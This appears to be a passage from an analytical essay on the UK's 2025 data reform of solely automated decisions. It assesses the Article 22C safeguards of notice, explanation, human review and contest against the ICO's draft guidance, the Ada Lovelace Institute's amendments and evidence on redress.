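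Clause 80 became section 80 of the 2025 Act. It also sets separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, whose decisions count as significant only if they affect the person adversely. These bodies may take a solely automated decision based on sensitive data if the person explicitly consents or if the law requires or authorises the decision.

The permission was due to take effect on 19 December 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). It took effect on 5 February 2026, after Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) on 29 January. These regulations preserve the old safeguards for decisions made before that date. If the warehouse company rejected the applicant on 4 February under the contract exception, he can still use his rights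 under the old Article 22. On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on guidance to the new rules, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

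## Whether the safeguards work in practice: notice, explanation and human review

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations leave most kinds of significant decision to a computer if they have four safeguards in place. Under the new Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. The old Article 22 already guaranteed the last three where a controller relied on contract or consent. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), is the fullest guide to what the new duties mean in practice.

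### Information about the decision

The controller must explain the particular decision after taking it. The ICO says that repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender must also explain how to challenge the refusal, and should do so when it tells the borrower the result. The ICO recommends systems that keep an audit trail of the main steps, so that staff can work out how the system produced the decision.

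Before a decision, people depend on the older duty to tell them about this kind of automation, which organisations usually meet with a privacy notice. In its March 2025 briefing, written after Kind had left, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed requiring controllers to notify people before and after a decision, disclose the extent of any human involvement and tell people about the safeguards. Its reason was that nobody can challenge an automated decision without knowing about it, which was the first of the requirements Kind had given MPs in 2020.

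The amendment would not have helped everyone Kind had in mind. Like the old Article 22, Article 22C does not cover a family whose social worker considers a risk score. Jeni Tennison pointed out another gap to MPs in 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. She wanted rights for "decision subjects", the people a decision affects, whether or not the organisation used data about them. An employer might use data about some workers to set targets for all of them.

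The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted controllers to give people a free, personalised explanation in plain language of which parts of their data had probably influenced the result, or what change in the data would have led to a better one. A lender might tell a borrower that two missed payments counted against her, or that she would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. Anna Thomas told the same MPs that, without such explanations, some workers know the rate they must hit to keep their jobs but not which factors the system takes into account. The system may ignore the time they spend with customers.

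The institute argued that existing law entitled people only to general information about a system's logic, but that was open to dispute. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. British courts do not have to follow that ruling, but the ICO also interprets Article 22C as requiring a concise explanation of why the specific person received that decision. If the final guidance keeps this interpretation, people should get much of what the institute asked for. However, the Act mentions only "information about decisions", which a court could read more narrowly.

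### Representations and human review

The right to make representations lets people put their side of the case and supply information the organisation missed, but it is of little use without a good explanation of the decision.

Human intervention is a review that a person requests after a solely automated decision. As under the old Article 22, the ICO expects a qualified reviewer to consider new evidence and be able to change the outcome. Spot checks do not count, because the affected person does not initiate them. Controllers should also keep records and look for patterns, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty. Looking for patterns could reveal some of the faults that Kind said could be found only by comparing many cases, but it would miss those that nobody complains about.

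The Ada Lovelace Institute feared that reviewers might lack the knowledge or the power to disagree with the computer's decision. It proposed requiring the human involved to have the competence and authority to understand and alter the decision. But the institute attached this test to Article 22A, which determines whether a decision is solely automated. The amendment would have made it harder for a company to escape the rules by having an untrained clerk approve scores, but it would not have set a standard for the person who reviews a decision after a complaint. The ICO's draft covers that person, though mostly with "should" rather than "must".

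The police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore get a human review without asking for one, but not be told about the decision or have a chance to respond to it.

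It is less certain that human involvement improves decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an experiment by D. Sele and M. Chugunova, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, in which human involvement made participants 7% more likely to support automated decision-making but generally made decisions less accurate. The institute used the first result as evidence that human oversight builds trust. It mentioned the second in a footnote, to support a warning that ministers might waive human involvement where it harms a system's performance.

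We can learn little from either result about a right of appeal. People who can routinely adjust a computer's answers may spoil good ones, whereas a reviewer on appeal sees only disputed cases and may have evidence the computer lacked. If anything, the loss of accuracy favours the 2025 Act's approach, in which a human steps in on request, over a rule that requires a human in every decision. It also supports the institute's demand for competent reviewers, because adding a person does not automatically improve the process.

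There is better evidence that people want to be able to appeal. The institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a nationally representative sample of the British public what would make them more comfortable with AI. In the 2025 briefing, the institute reported that 54% wanted clear explanations of how AI works and 50% wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) also gives 54% for explanations, but 59% for appeals, so one of the appeal figures may be a mistake. On either figure, at least half of the respondents wanted appeal procedures. The survey did not measure how many would use the right, the objection Damian Hinds had raised when Kind cited surveys.

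### Contesting the decision

The organisation must give people a way to challenge a decision and tell them how to use it. The ICO does not expect an elaborate procedure, and recognises that people may make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision at the same time. The time limit is one month, or up to three in some cases, as it was under the old Article 22.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to add a one-month limit to Article 22C, warning that organisations could otherwise take months or years. The warning exaggerated the risk, since the ICO was already applying a one-month limit. The institute's version did not provide for an extension.

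Another amendment would have required controllers to complete an impact assessment and put the safeguards fully in place before taking any solely automated significant decision. They would also have had to publish details of the safeguards and how to use them. This was the institute's most direct response to its worry that companies treat a permission less seriously than a ban. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) explains that organisations must already assess automated decision-making that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The amendment would have extended that duty to all solely automated significant decisions.

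The institute proposed nine amendments on automated decisions, and none of them appears in section 80 of the Act. The ICO's draft partly makes up for their absence, especially on explanations and the reviewer's authority.

Even with all nine amendments, an organisation would have judged challenges to its own automated decisions. For example, if a lender's reviewer confirms the refusal of a loan, the borrower has to look for help elsewhere.

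### When the organisation refuses to change its decision

In 2023, while Kind was director, the institute commissioned the law firm AWO to examine how well the law would protect people from harm by AI. AWO considered three invented scenarios: a system that manages shifts at work, one that analyses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) for a mortgage application, and a Department for Work and Pensions chatbot that advises people applying for benefits. It assumed that the government's AI proposals had taken effect and that the DPDI Bill had passed. The Ada Lovelace Institute published AWO's ratings:

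| Question | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation consider legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
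| Could the person realistically enforce it? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant has good legal rights and can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. But AWO thought the algorithm's logic was so opaque that the applicant would struggle to identify the harm, even with the information that data protection law provides. The worker would have to bring a civil claim to enforce data protection rights, while an employment tribunal would help only some workers, depending on their employment status or whether they could show discrimination.

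AWO did not expect the ICO or the Equality and Human Rights Commission to fill these gaps. It found they lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably, and had "not always made full use of the powers they have". It had more confidence in the Financial Conduct Authority, which focuses on one sector and has strong powers. Alex Lawrence-Archer, an AWO solicitor quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, said people needed both rights and realistic ways to enforce them.

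The ratings are lawyers' judgments about hypothetical cases, so they do not measure how often real people fail to get redress. There are also no separate scores for the law without the Bill, so the ratings do not show how much worse the Bill would have made things. The chatbot is a weak test of the rules on automated decisions in particular because, if it only gives advice, it may not take any decision that either the old Article 22 or the new Article 22C would cover.

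In *Regulating AI in the UK*, published that July, the Ada Lovelace Institute used AWO's findings to criticise the Bill. The government had set out five principles, including "contestability and redress", for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, and did not plan a general AI law. The institute called the changes to data protection "a serious misstep", arguing that a plan which relied on existing law would fail if ministers weakened that law at the same time.

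This criticism is strongest for recruitment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, and weaker for finance. Ministers had also promised regulators central support with expertise and monitoring. The institute welcomed this but doubted it would be enough without more money for the regulators themselves. It recommended piloting an AI ombudsman to help people resolve complaints or direct them to the right regulator. This would have given the worker in AWO's scenario help similar to what the mortgage applicant already had.

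The institute and AWO returned to the subject in December 2025, long after Kind had left. They found that the law in England and Wales gave "no meaningful protection" against harms from advanced AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). In one of their four scenarios, described in Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, an assistant gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant. The assistant makes no decision that anyone could contest, so better safeguards under Article 22C would make no difference.

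### Who defines meaningful human involvement

Article 22D of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a "similarly significant" effect. These regulations can determine whether the safeguards apply. If ministers declared that a clerk's brief look at a score was meaningful, decisions of that kind would no longer count as solely automated, and the controller would not have to provide any of the safeguards in Article 22C.

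The Act already sets a much lower threshold for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so an opportunity that nobody uses is apparently enough to keep a decision out of that category.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the government wanted the power so that the law could keep up with "constantly emerging technologies" and changing expectations about which decisions are significant. Some in industry shared this concern. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a data committee at the International Regulatory Strategy Group, told MPs in 2023 that the Bill had to be future-proof because AI was changing so fast.

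Birtwistle, speaking for the institute under Kind, told the same committee that it would make more sense to leave the interpretation to the ICO. He also wanted the Bill to include a request for ICO guidance on the Article 22C safeguards, because that guidance would strongly influence how firms built the safeguards into their systems. According to Parallel Parliament, John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, had already told the MPs that his office would need to issue guidance on meaningful human involvement.

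In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed removing the ministers' powers over both definitions and requiring the ICO to publish guidance within six months of the Act coming into force. It argued that the ICO could draw on its investigations, research and contact with industry, whereas a future government might waive human involvement because it was inconvenient for a new technology. That concern is fair, because ministers could use the powers to weaken protections as well as strengthen them. But they would need Parliament's approval, and regulations would give companies more certainty than guidance, which does not bind the courts.

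Ministers could also use Article 22D to strengthen the rules, for example by declaring that approval by somebody with no authority to change a decision is not meaningful involvement. A separate power lets them add safeguards, impose further requirements or rule out inadequate measures, but not amend Article 22C itself. They could therefore require personalised explanations or publication without another Act. One of the institute's amendments would have deleted the controller's duty to comply with regulations made under this power. The institute said another of its amendments made the reference to those regulations redundant, but that amendment removed only the powers over the two definitions. Under the wording Parliament passed, the deletion would have weakened the protection the institute wanted to improve.

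### The position in late 2026

The ICO had planned to publish its final guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026. Its consultation on the draft ran until 29 May. On 13 November, more than nine months after the new rules took effect, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare the code (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). This is close to the role Birtwistle wanted for the regulator, although ministers keep their powers under Article 22D. The ICO was still gathering evidence in October, when it asked firms about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks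 with some independence. Its questions covered how agents log what they do and who counts as the controller (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

The ICO's work gives the best evidence of how organisations behave. Its report on recruitment, published alongside the draft guidance, found weak human oversight, inconsistent safeguards and poor transparency, according to Mondaq. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the report also considered what employers should tell candidates and the concern that candidates might use the information to game the system. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) likewise describes human involvement and transparency as inconsistent in practice.

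These findings support the institute's doubts, and they come from a regulator that had backed the reform. But the recruitment report appeared less than two months after the new rules took effect, so most of the practice it describes must date from the ban under the old Article 22. The report is evidence that employers neglect safeguards, and did so under the ban, but not that the new permission has made the neglect worse.

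In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached similar conclusions about AI more widely in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It acknowledged that AI could benefit human rights, but found that people often do not know when AI affects them and that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress.

The ICO's handling of complaints is also disputed. In June 2026 critics accused it of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). They compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin". Paul Arnold, then the ICO's deputy chief executive, had argued for setting priorities in 2023, telling MPs that the ICO added far more value by advising organisations early on difficult questions. Early advice may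 well prevent more harm than individual investigations, but it is little help to a job applicant whose rejection the employer has already upheld on review, and who may have to go to court if the ICO does not take up the complaint.
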